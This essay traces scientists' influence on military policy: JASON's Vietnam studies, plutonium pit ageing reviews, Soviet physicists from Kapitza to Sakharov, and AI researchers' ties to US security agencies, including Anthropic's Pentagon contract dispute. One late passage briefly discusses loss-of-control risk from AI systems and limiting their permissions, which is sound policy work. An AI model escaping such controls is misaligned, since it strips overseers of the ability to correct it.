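By early 1966 many JASON members were troubled by the bombing of North Vietnam, which seemed endless and largely ineffective. Deitchman worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which then managed JASON, and recalled in *An Insider's Account* that the members hoped to help the country find a way out. With help from George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, they asked Robert McNamara whether he would welcome a summer study on the subject, and he said he would.

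The result was a plan for an electronic barrier. Aircraft would drop sensors along the routes that North Vietnam used to send men and supplies south. The sensors would detect movement and radio the data to computers, and other aircraft would then attack. If the barrier worked, the United States would have less reason to bomb the North. But the plan was still violent, calling for 10,000 anti-personnel pellet bombs a month, among other weapons.

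People usually credit or blame JASON for the barrier. Freeman Dyson, a physicist and JASON member, said this was wrong, and that a separate group called Jason East had done the research. The science writer Ann Finkbeiner, in a passage from her book *The Jasons* quoted by the blogger bfeldman68, writes that Jason East chose the types of mines and bombs and suggested which aircraft should drop them. On 30 August 1966 six men, including Kistiakowsky and the JASON member William Nierenberg, presented the plan to McNamara.

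McNamara then set up a task force to build the barrier. In another passage quoted by bfeldman68, Finkbeiner names eight JASON members on the task force's scientific committee, including Richard Garwin and Marvin Goldberger. So Dyson seems right that other scientists designed the weapons. But JASON members started the study, helped present the plan and advised on building it, so the group still bears much of the responsibility.

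The scientists clearly influenced McNamara, who might never have built such a barrier without them. But they had offered the barrier as a substitute for bombing, and the government built it while continuing to bomb. American aircraft were still attacking targets around Hanoi a year later, while Kissinger's French messengers were trying to arrange talks.

### The case against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam

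The second study began with a remark Dyson overheard in the spring of 1966. A senior Pentagon official with access to President Johnson said it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Dyson and three other members, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, were appalled and decided to work out what would happen if the United States used small nuclear weapons in the war.

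The JASON scientists finished their secret report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, in March 1967. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (2012), they assumed that the war would stay in the region and that neither superpower would attack the other's homeland. They therefore set aside the most obvious objection to using the bomb, that it might start a world war, and argued that using it would be a mistake even if it didn't.

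Nuclear weapons are most useful against large, fixed targets. The enemy's forces were spread out through the countryside and offered few of these, but American forces depended on big bases and ports. In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues therefore also looked at what nuclear attacks would do to American forces, and included an appendix on the helicopter park at An Khe and the harbour at Da Nang.

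The four warned that if the United States used nuclear weapons first, China or the Soviet Union might supply some to North Vietnam and the Viet Cong. American forces might then be "essentially annihilated" (reproduced in the Congressional Record, 2003). They also thought that the political effects of first use would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

Weinberg later admitted that the conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning". He said that he would not have helped to write the report if he had expected a different answer, for ethical reasons that do not appear in it. This is awkward for a group that offers independent analysis. If four scientists who favoured nuclear weapons had said the same about a report recommending them, their opponents would have dismissed the report.

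Still, an argument can be sound whatever its authors hoped to find, and officers could check this one's specific claims about bases and targets. Leaving out the ethics probably made it more persuasive to them, but it also hid from McNamara that his advisers wanted a particular answer.

The report reached McNamara, but how much it changed is hard to say. Deitchman said that, as far as he knew, talk of using nuclear weapons in the war stopped afterwards. Gordon MacDonald, another JASON member and an executive at the Institute for Defense Analyses, said in 1998 that the report's grim picture had a major effect on Johnson and McNamara. He also thought it was central to the disagreements with the Joint Chiefs of Staff that led McNamara to leave office.

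Both men worked for the institute that managed JASON, and MacDonald was speaking thirty years later. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs also disagreed about many other things, including the bombing. Levi points out in *JASON's Tactical Lessons* that nobody knows how seriously officials considered using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. If the remark Dyson overheard wasn't serious, the four scientists may have advised against something the government was never going to do.

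Secrecy also made the authors look like supporters of using nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. The report's title became public while its contents stayed classified, so friends in France and Italy learned only that Dyson had written something on the subject. In *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, Dyson said this had unpleasant consequences but he thought the study had been worth it. The Pentagon took 19 years to answer a request for the report and released it only in 2003.

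Dyson was more bitter about another secret study, codenamed Oregon Trail, in which historians analysed earlier conflicts, including Britain's campaign against insurgents in Malaya. He wrote in *What is JASON?* that there was no military reason to keep their findings secret, and that the war might have been less disastrous if the public had seen them.

### The protests

In 1971 the Pentagon Papers revealed JASON's part in the barrier. The next year the Berkeley physicist Charles Schwartz and a group of activists published *Science Against the People*, a booklet accusing JASON's members of developing "automated warfare" for the Pentagon (Schwartz 1972). That summer physicists in Europe confronted JASON members who had come to speak at scientific meetings. Protesters called Garwin a "baby killer", and someone burned down MacDonald's garage.

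Members answered that many of them had publicly opposed the war as citizens and had hoped to change American policy from the inside. Some critics thought this was beside the point. They complained that JASON's members discussed Vietnam as if it were a technical problem and never mentioned the Vietnamese people the barrier's bombs would kill.

The nuclear study is the members' best defence, because they used their access to argue against something they thought monstrous. Critics have their strongest evidence in the barrier, because the government used the members' advice to fight the war differently while continuing the part they objected to. JASON's design helped its members give honest answers, but it could not control how the government used them. Some members who opposed the war left the group. Others turned to unclassified work on subjects such as acid rain and global warming.

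### Who chooses the members, and who pays

In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office that then oversaw JASON, tried to choose three new members. JASON refused, and DARPA cut its ties. This threatened the whole group, because other sponsors' money also passed through DARPA. After negotiations and a letter from Representative Rush Holt, a more senior Pentagon office took over oversight of JASON.

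That office nearly ended JASON in 2019. According to an official quoted in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019), the Pentagon held a five-year umbrella contract, and any agency could add an order for a study. The contract was due to expire on 31 March, and the Pentagon had been taking bids for a new one. Three days before that date, it cancelled the competition and offered to pay for a single study, with no way for other agencies to order their own.

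A Pentagon spokesperson said that the department now needed only one study and that this made the most economic sense. Aftergood, an analyst at FAS, suspected that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). JASON had disagreed with officials before, as in 2009, when it found that the country did not need a new generation of nuclear weapons. But nobody has shown that such disagreements were the reason for the Pentagon's decision.

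Having a range of sponsors had not protected JASON, since they all relied on the same contract, but it did help the group get a new one. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the nuclear weapons programme, wanted several studies from JASON. On 25 April the agency's head, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, offered the group an eight-month contract.

Congress then ordered the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON through a different office from the one that had dropped it, as FAS reported that December. The Pentagon requested no money for JASON the following year, so the House added $3 million to cover its overheads. PSAC had no such protection when Nixon abolished it in 1973, because it served only the president.

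The Pentagon now appears to hold the main contract again, and other agencies can still commission work. MITRE, a non-profit company, handles the administration. The studies it has managed since then include one for the NNSA on how long plutonium lasts.

### How long does a pit last?

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. As plutonium atoms decay, they damage the metal around them, although some of the damage repairs itself. Designers give the weapon a margin, so it still works if the metal changes slightly. A pit reaches the end of its life when ageing has used up too much of that margin, which happens at different ages in different types of weapon. Most American pits date from about 1978 to 1989, and the factory that made them has closed.

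JASON first studied pits in 2006, after Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that opposes new pit production, asked Senator Jeff Bingaman for an independent review. JASON checked work by Los Alamos and Livermore that used old nuclear test data, laboratory experiments and computer simulations. It concluded that most types of weapon had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" as far as the plutonium was concerned, and that there were ways to compensate for the shorter lifetimes of the others.

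Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, has since questioned this. According to Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*, he says scientists at the two laboratories were under pressure to agree on something JASON could review and left important questions unresolved. If he is right, JASON's independence was of limited help, because its members could judge only the evidence the laboratories gave them.

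JASON did its second study in the summer of 2019, soon after the NNSA had saved the group. A Senate committee had asked for a full review, but this was too much for one summer, so JASON wrote a short letter instead. JASON found no "impending issues" for the stockpile but recommended restarting pit production "as expeditiously as possible", because rebuilding the factories would take many years and even on the best schedule some weapons would have pits eighty years old by then.

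The public could not check JASON's advice. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that the letter "provides no data at all on anything" to support faster production, as FAS's *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* reported. That is a better criticism than the timing, which looks suspicious because the letter pleased the agency that had just rescued JASON. The NNSA (2020) agreed with the letter and sent it to Congress. But the Senate committee had requested the study before the Pentagon cancelled JASON's contract, and JASON also complained that research on ageing had not had enough priority for a decade.

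People on each side cited the parts of JASON's advice that suited them. The trade newspaper Defense Daily reported that JASON had endorsed a fast start. Critics writing in Scientific American used JASON's complaint about research to suggest that the NNSA might not want to know how long pits last. If pits last 200 years, the agency could justify the cost of new ones only by its wish for new warheads.

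### The summary that the NNSA blacked out

Congress ordered another study in its 2024 spending legislation, and JASON completed the unclassified summary on 25 March 2026. Tests had begun to show some effects of ageing after 2010. But JASON concluded in *Plutonium Aging* (2026) that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not "call into question present weapons performance".

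JASON still supported building the capacity to make pits, but it no longer recommended hurrying. It told the NNSA to prioritize underground experiments that compress plutonium without starting a nuclear explosion, and production capabilities that "may be needed" for future problems. A factory takes so long to build that a government might sensibly start before it knows whether it will need one.

The public nearly missed all this. The Union of Concerned Scientists and Nuclear Watch New Mexico requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act. On 15 July 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists published what the NNSA had sent it (*NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores*, 2026). The agency had blacked out every word of the findings, although the cover and the foot of each page were marked "Unclassified". It cited an exemption that agencies use to protect internal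 deliberations.

The public had only until the next day to comment on the NNSA's draft environmental study of pit production. On 7 August the agency released the whole summary. Savannah River Site Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) argues that the agency was forced to release it and should accept new comments. The NNSA has not released the full report.

### What each side makes of it

The NNSA plans to make at least 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. Its working estimate for the new plant is $25 billion, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026).

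Opponents stress that the existing pits work. The director of Nuclear Watch New Mexico said that the "plutonium aging excuse doesn't really hold water", and his group called the phrase "may be needed" a weak endorsement. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that JASON's findings do not justify 80 pits a year, much less the 205 the government has also considered. They believe the real purpose is to build new warheads, which could encourage an arms race.

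Supporters of pit production can point to JASON's recommendation to establish it. *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (Fretwell, 2026) notes that the NNSA and its critics read the summary differently. In its draft environmental study, the agency had written that many old pits would need replacing "in the coming years" and that reusing stored ones would not remove the risk of ageing. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, made the argument more carefully in 2021. He said nobody could prove that the old pits would fail or that they would keep working, so the country should make new ones immediately and stop worrying about it. The agency also has a legal argument that doesn't depend on ageing, because Congress has required it to be able to make 80 pits a year.

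Each side goes further than JASON did. Savannah River Site Watch concluded that no new pits are needed, but JASON wanted the ability to make them. In December 2025 the Office of Senator Warren (2025) wrote that JASON had recommended "some level" of production in 2019, but left out how urgent the recommendation had been. The new summary also doesn't support the NNSA's claim that many pits will need replacing soon.

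Even if pits were known to last 100 years, the number to make each year would still depend on how many weapons the United States wants to maintain. The physicist Frank von Hippel says the target of 80 a year comes from dividing 4,000 pits by 50 years, although the United States deploys fewer than 2,000. Suppose that the average pit dates from 1983, that each lasts exactly 100 years, and that large-scale production starts in 2035. Replacing them all within the remaining 48 years would take about 83 pits a year for 4,000 weapons, or about 42 for 2,000.

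So the number of pits needed depends as much on the size of the arsenal as on the age of the plutonium, and the president and Congress decide the arsenal's size. JASON's summary does not recommend a number.

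## Does the political system decide? Soviet physicists and the Kremlin

American scientists who lost an argument inside the government could take it to Congress, a newspaper or a rival agency. Soviet physicists had no legislature that could refuse funding and no newspaper that would print their objections. If scientists need an independent legislature or press to influence nuclear policy, Soviet physicists should have had almost no influence.

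An American president who agreed with his scientists still had to win over other people. Kennedy, for example, needed two-thirds of the Senate for a test ban. A Soviet leader had fewer people to persuade. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that centralised power made it harder for Soviet scientists to reach a decision-maker, but made their advice more likely to become policy if they did.

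### What the physicists could bargain with

In April 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin urging him to start nuclear research. Flerov had noticed that American journals were no longer publishing papers on nuclear physics, a silence that Szilard had campaigned for, and he rightly concluded that the Americans had a secret project.

Rudolf Peierls told this story in The New York Review of Books, in his review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. He was unsure whether the letter made a difference by itself, since Soviet intelligence had also obtained the British MAUD report, which Peierls's own memorandum had helped bring about.

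After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme. He put Lavrenti Beria, the longtime head of the secret police, in charge, with the physicist Igor Kurchatov as scientific director. When they met in January 1946, Stalin promised Kurchatov all the help he needed and told him not to worry about saving money. But Kurchatov also noted misgivings at the meeting about whom four leading physicists were really working for.

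Stalin could not easily replace these people, and this protected them. In 1948 the party let the charlatan Trofim Lysenko use a meeting to destroy Soviet genetics. Some Moscow physicists planned a similar meeting on physics for March 1949, but it never took place. According to The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), another review of Holloway's book, Stalin called it off and told Beria, "Leave them in peace." He is said to have added that they could always shoot the physicists later. The physicist Lev Landau joked that the atomic bomb had first worked as a defensive weapon when it protected Jewish colleagues from Stalin's last purge.

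The bomb protected Soviet physicists and their field, but it did not give them a say in what the weapons were for. Most of them do not seem to have wanted a say at first. Andrei Sakharov, who joined the hydrogen bomb project in 1948, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed their work was "absolutely necessary as a means of achieving a balance in the world".

### Kapitza's letters

Peter Kapitza did ask for a say. He had spent thirteen years at Cambridge when the Soviet government stopped him from going back in 1934. He often wrote to Stalin and other leaders, and some of his letters worked. After the secret police arrested Landau in 1938, Kapitza argued that Soviet science needed him, and the police released Landau a year later.

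In 1945 Kapitza was one of two scientists on the nine-member committee that ran the bomb project under Beria. On 3 October he complained to Stalin that Beria did not respect scientists. He wrote that an emperor once had a patriarch beside him, and that sooner or later the state would have to give scientists that rank. On 25 November he compared Beria to a conductor who waved the baton but did not understand the score. He also thought the project was copying the Americans instead of looking for a quicker and cheaper method. He asked Stalin to show Beria the letter.

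Stalin did show Beria the letter, and Beria spread the rumour that Kapitza was unpatriotic and did not want to work on the bomb. Some people in the West later took this story as evidence that Kapitza opposed nuclear weapons on moral grounds. Holloway read the letters when they were published in Moscow and reported in The New York Review of Books that he found no such opposition in them. Kapitza objected to how Beria was running the project. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, also suggests that Kapitza wanted to run it himself. Kapitza had complained that he felt responsible for the whole project but had no power to do things his way, and he proposed that no administrator's order should take effect without a scientist's signature.

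Stalin released Kapitza from the project that December but changed nothing else he had complained about. Beria asked for permission to arrest Kapitza. Stalin refused but promised to remove him, and a commission then condemned the method of making oxygen that Kapitza had invented. Kapitza lost his institute in August 1946 and spent the next several years doing small experiments at his country house. He got the institute back in 1955, after Stalin had died and Beria had been shot.

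Kapitza may also have been wrong about copying the Americans. Kurchatov had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, and Stalin wanted a bomb as soon as possible. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the crash programme began. A cheaper design of its own could easily have taken longer.

### The warning of 1954

By March 1954 both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons, and Kurchatov was worried. He and three other senior scientists, Abram Alikhanov, Isaak Kikoin and A. P. Vinogradov, drafted an article warning that an atomic war could end all life on Earth. They wrote that the world's stockpiles would be large enough to do this within a few years, and that about a hundred hydrogen bombs would be enough.

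They presented this as a reply to Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan for sharing nuclear material. They said the plan would not reduce the danger, because power stations also make plutonium. On 1 April the minister in charge of the weapons programme sent the draft to Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, and proposed publishing it under the names of other scientists who were well known abroad and had no connection with the bomb.

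Georgii Malenkov, the head of the government, had already said something similar. On 12 March he told voters that a war with modern weapons "would mean the end of world civilization". Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok, who described the draft in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994), think Malenkov may have heard the physicists' argument before he spoke. But he cannot have read the finished draft by then, because it mentions two American tests, the second on 27 March. He could also have got the idea from news of the first test, which had spread fallout over a huge area of the Pacific.

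Khrushchev and Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov were Malenkov's rivals, and one or both apparently blocked the article. In April Malenkov retreated and said that a war would destroy only capitalism. At a party meeting the following January, transcribed in the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), Khrushchev called Malenkov's original statement "theoretically incorrect". Molotov said communists existed to overthrow capitalism and should not be predicting that everyone would die. Malenkov lost his post within weeks.

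Molotov also complained that Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the French communist physicist, had written the same "gibberish". Soviet officials had published Joliot-Curie's warning about the end of humanity anyway because they did not want to embarrass him, but the head of the Soviet bomb project could not give Soviet readers the same warning.

After Malenkov was ousted, Khrushchev adopted much of his position. In 1956 the party dropped its doctrine that another world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok infer that the physicists' warning had reached the leadership. That is possible, but Khrushchev had other sources, including his own briefings on the weapons and public American statements that one bomb could destroy a city. His earlier attack on Malenkov does not show what he believed, because he was trying to remove a rival.

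### Sakharov counts the victims

Early in 1957 Kurchatov asked Sakharov to write an article against the American "clean bomb", which Teller and Lawrence promised Eisenhower that June. The government wanted propaganda, but Sakharov took the question seriously and worked out how many people even a perfectly clean bomb would harm.

Any nuclear explosion in the air releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. The carbon spreads around the world and gets into everyone's body, where it decays over thousands of years. Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, estimated the harm from one megaton as follows:

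1. The carbon would deliver a total dose of 0.00075 roentgens per person, spread over about 8,000 years and many generations.
2. The world's population over that time would average 30 billion.
3. Each roentgen would cause hereditary disease in one person in 10,000. About 2 per cent of births involved such diseases, and he took natural radiation, at 10 roentgens in a lifetime, to cause a twentieth of them.
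4. Cancer and other effects would triple this, to three people in 10,000.

Multiplying 30 billion by 0.00075 and then by 0.0003 gives 6,750 victims per megaton. Sakharov rounded along the way and got 6,600. Radioactive strontium and caesium from ordinary bombs would add about half as many again, so he put the total at 10,000 per megaton. Countries had already tested about 50 megatons, which by his estimate meant 500,000 victims.

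This depends on the assumption that no dose is too small to do harm. On Sakharov's figures, the carbon from one megaton adds a risk of about one in 600 million for someone who lives sixty years. Teller could therefore call the tests practically safe for any one person, while Sakharov multiplied the same risk by the number of people who would ever be exposed. Nobody could prove that a test had caused a particular death, and Sakharov thought this made the tests worse because the crime could never be punished. Frank von Hippel checked the estimate in 1990 and found that Sakharov had put the dose somewhat too high and the risk from a given dose somewhat too low, but he thought the total agreed well with modern figures.

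Sakharov's method also suggests that the 1954 warning was exaggerated. It gives an estimate of about ten million victims over thousands of years from a hundred ten-megaton bombs. Blast, fire and heavy fallout near the targets would kill far more people, but that would still fall far short of ending all life.

Khrushchev had halted Soviet tests in March 1958, and he personally approved Sakharov's articles on fallout that summer. But the Americans and British were still testing, and he decided to resume in the autumn. Sakharov persuaded Kurchatov to fly to the Crimea and ask Khrushchev to wait, but he refused. The risk from fallout had not changed since Khrushchev approved the articles, but he no longer wanted to stop testing.

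### Two chairs

The next halt in testing began late in 1958 and lasted almost three years. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told the leading weapons scientists at a Kremlin meeting that he would end it. Only Sakharov openly objected. He passed Khrushchev a note saying that new tests would mainly help the Americans and endanger the talks on a test ban.

Eisenhower's advisers had told him in 1958 that stopping tests would help the United States, and Sakharov was now telling Khrushchev that it would help the Soviet Union. A ban could not have given each country a military advantage over the other, but it might still have made both safer.

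Khrushchev replied at dinner, in front of everyone. He said he would be a "jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, and that scientists should make the bombs and leave politics to the politicians, according to sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist*. Sakharov went back to work, and that October the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons that he had helped develop. He estimated that this one explosion would eventually harm about half a million people.

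In 1962 Sakharov tried to stop the second of two nuclear tests. The Soviet Union now had two weapons laboratories, and their bomb designs were so similar that he thought testing one would be enough. He appealed to Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge, and then telephoned Khrushchev, but the second test went ahead. Sakharov put his head on the table and wept. He called it the most terrible lesson of his life: "you can't sit on two chairs."

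This failure affected Sakharov more than the one in 1961 had. In 1961 he could suppose that Khrushchev knew things about foreign policy that he did not. The question in 1962 was technical, and although Sakharov understood it as well as anyone, his understanding made no difference.

He had more success with the partial test ban. In 1962 a colleague, Viktor Adamsky, suggested that the government take up the old American idea of banning all tests except those underground. Sakharov took this to Slavsky, who later told him that people at the top were interested. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* is probably too generous in crediting Sakharov with convincing Soviet leaders to accept the treaty of 1963. The United States and Britain had formally proposed such a ban in August 1962, so Khrushchev did not need Sakharov to tell him about it, and the Cuban missile crisis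 that October gave him a strong reason to want an agreement. But support from Soviet weapons designers may have made it easier for Khrushchev to accept. Sakharov said only that he was proud of his contribution.

### How Sakharov lost his access

In February 1967 Sakharov wrote to Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, asking him to release four young dissidents. According to *The Turning Point* on sakharov.space, the authorities took away one of his posts and halved his pay, but kept him as a deputy scientific director.

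That July Sakharov sent the party's Central Committee a secret letter on missile defence. Prime Minister Kosygin had just rejected President Johnson's proposal to limit it. Sakharov thought the government should take the Americans at their word and agree, because a race in missile defence would make nuclear war more likely. He enclosed an article for the Soviet press, which he hoped would also help American scientists restrain their own hawks. The party would not let him publish it.

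The government signed a treaty limiting missile defence five years later. Its policy now matched Sakharov's advice, but there is little sign that he caused the change. Millionshchikov and others had been making the same case since 1964, and they still had access to the leadership.

Early in 1968 Sakharov wrote an essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom. This time he did not ask permission, and he let it circulate in typed copies. When KGB chief Yuri Andropov learned of this, he sent Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of Sakharov's laboratory, to persuade him to withdraw it. According to Sakharov's memoirs, Khariton read the essay overnight on a train and told him its content was awful.

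A Dutch newspaper published the essay on 6 July, and The New York Times followed on 22 July. Publishers around the world printed 18 million copies within about a year. Sakharov visited his office for the last time on 11 July, and officials soon barred him from all secret work. Despite this enormous audience, he could not reach the people who decided Soviet policy. In 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. Kapitza wrote to Andropov on his behalf, arguing, much as he had for Landau, that the state should not treat people of great talent like everyone else.

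### A cheap answer to Star Wars

After Reagan announced his Star Wars programme in 1983, Soviet leaders had to decide whether to build a missile defence of their own. Evgeny Velikhov, the Academy vice-president who later let American seismologists into Kazakhstan, advised against it. He led a committee of scientists that included Roald Sagdeev, director of the Space Research Institute. They argued that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based defence by using decoys, building rockets that burned out faster, or attacking the satellites, all for a few per cent of what the defence would cost the Americans. American critics of Star Wars were making much the same argument, and the two groups talked to each other.

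Soviet weapons designers saw an opportunity and proposed large space and missile defence programmes. In July 1985, four months after Gorbachev came to power, the government approved many of them. Gorbachev listened to Velikhov, who went with him to the summits at Geneva and Reykjavik. Gorbachev increasingly spoke of an "asymmetric" response, and the Soviet Union never built a full version of Star Wars. But in May 1987 it launched a test version of an orbital laser station, which failed to reach orbit.

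Velikhov's advice suited Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons. It was also useful because he could not easily refuse the designers on a technical question without scientists' support. Eisenhower had needed PSAC for the same reason.

But if Star Wars was easy to defeat, the Soviet Union had little reason to hold up missile cuts because of it. Gorbachev still held them up at Reykjavik in October 1986. Two months later he phoned Sakharov in Gorky to tell him he could come home. At a forum in Moscow in February 1987, Sakharov called Star Wars a "Maginot line in space", expensive and ineffective, and urged the government to agree to deep missile cuts without waiting for a deal on Star Wars.

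On 28 February Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on medium-range missiles. Sakharov was probably less influential than the timing suggests, because Aleksandr Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, had been urging the same step in private, and the Politburo discussed it two days before the announcement. The offer also fell short of what Sakharov had asked for, since the government went on linking cuts in long-range missiles to Star Wars until September 1989.

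### Access or convenience?

Favoring scientists' advice when it suited them did not set Soviet leaders apart from American ones. Khrushchev's treatment of the fallout articles in 1958 fits this pattern well, but Eisenhower also chose Rabi over Teller because he preferred Rabi's answer. Advice that suits a leader can still change the result if he needs expert support to get what he wants past his generals.

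Centralised power sometimes helped scientists. Szilard won Khrushchev over to Pugwash, and Khrushchev overruled his Foreign Ministry. In 1986 American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan within two months of signing an agreement. That would have been hard to arrange if the Soviet military could have taken its objections to a parliament.

Rivalry between agencies did not help much by itself. The Soviet Union, like the United States, had two weapons laboratories, and it had many competing missile designers. Their rivalry produced the duplicate test in 1962 and the many proposals in 1985. Los Alamos exposed Livermore's bad measurements of the X-ray laser, but it did so in a country where Congress could investigate and newspapers could print Woodruff's letters.

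A free press and a legislature would have helped Soviet scientists most after a leader had turned them down. When Nixon ignored Garwin's report on the supersonic airliner, Garwin could take his objections to Congress, and he went on advising the government for decades. Sakharov had no legal way to take his argument further after the party rejected his letter on missile defence.

Soviet scientists also had to start again whenever the leader changed. Sakharov could still reach Brezhnev by telephone in 1967, when he was trying to protect Lake Baikal from a factory's waste. Brezhnev avoided the subject, and they never spoke again.

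## AI researchers and the security agencies today

Sakharov lost his chance to be heard when Brezhnev stopped discussing things with him. AI researchers in the United States have more ways to reach officials, but many of those channels go through a few companies that also want to sell to the government.

The role someone plays therefore matters. An adviser gives opinions to officials, who can stop asking for them. An employee of an AI company can argue with managers, speak out or resign, but usually doesn't decide what the company sells. The company itself is a supplier and can refuse to sell on terms it dislikes, just as officials can refuse to buy. Some people have more than one role. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, publishes essays on the dangers of AI and also negotiates with the Pentagon over contracts.

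### How researchers reach officials

Some researchers work directly for governments. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test companies' AI models for dangerous abilities. Both were called "AI safety institutes" until their governments renamed them in 2025. The American testing still depends largely on companies' willingness to cooperate. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary regime for the most advanced models, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

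Others sit on advisory boards. In 2026 the Pentagon merged the Defense Science Board, which had advised it since the 1950s, with the newer Defense Innovation Board.

Researchers can also publish advice, though agencies can ignore it without penalty. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) suggests a way for defence and intelligence agencies to reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system. An agency would start from the tests it already uses for a particular job, then work back to which of the system's abilities and permissions to limit. An assistant that sorts satellite images, for example, probably doesn't need permission to send email.

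Security agencies can't ignore the AI companies so easily. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) of the Center for a New American Security warned that expertise on advanced AI was concentrated in a few firms, and that voluntary information-sharing with the government was already under strain. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures in August, while lawmakers criticized its "ad-hoc" strategy and companies pitched ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. An official in those talks would have trouble telling whether a company was offering safety advice or promoting its own business.

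Critics also object to the arrangement itself. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that Cold War analysts set limits on acceptable risk for nuclear systems, while governments have agreed on no such limits for AI. It argues that AI technologists have set their own instead and weakened the standards that defence systems used to meet.

### Anthropic's contract and its two limits

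Anthropic makes Claude, an AI model that can write, program and carry out tasks on a computer. American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

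Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, and it had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law was not enough protection. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another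 supplier.

The Pentagon answered that elected officials and the officers under them decide how to fight, within the law, and that a company should have no veto. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

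Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

### Two laws and two courts

On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

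| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge suspends the designation | 8 April: the judges refuse to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also threw out Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon had first suggested that Anthropic might have a back door into its systems. It had since retreated from that claim, leaving only its argument that it couldn't trust a company that had become so hostile in the press.

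Lin thought the government's behaviour showed that it did not fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security a few days before declaring Anthropic a danger to it. His department also kept negotiating after the ban, telling the company "we are very close here". Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else.

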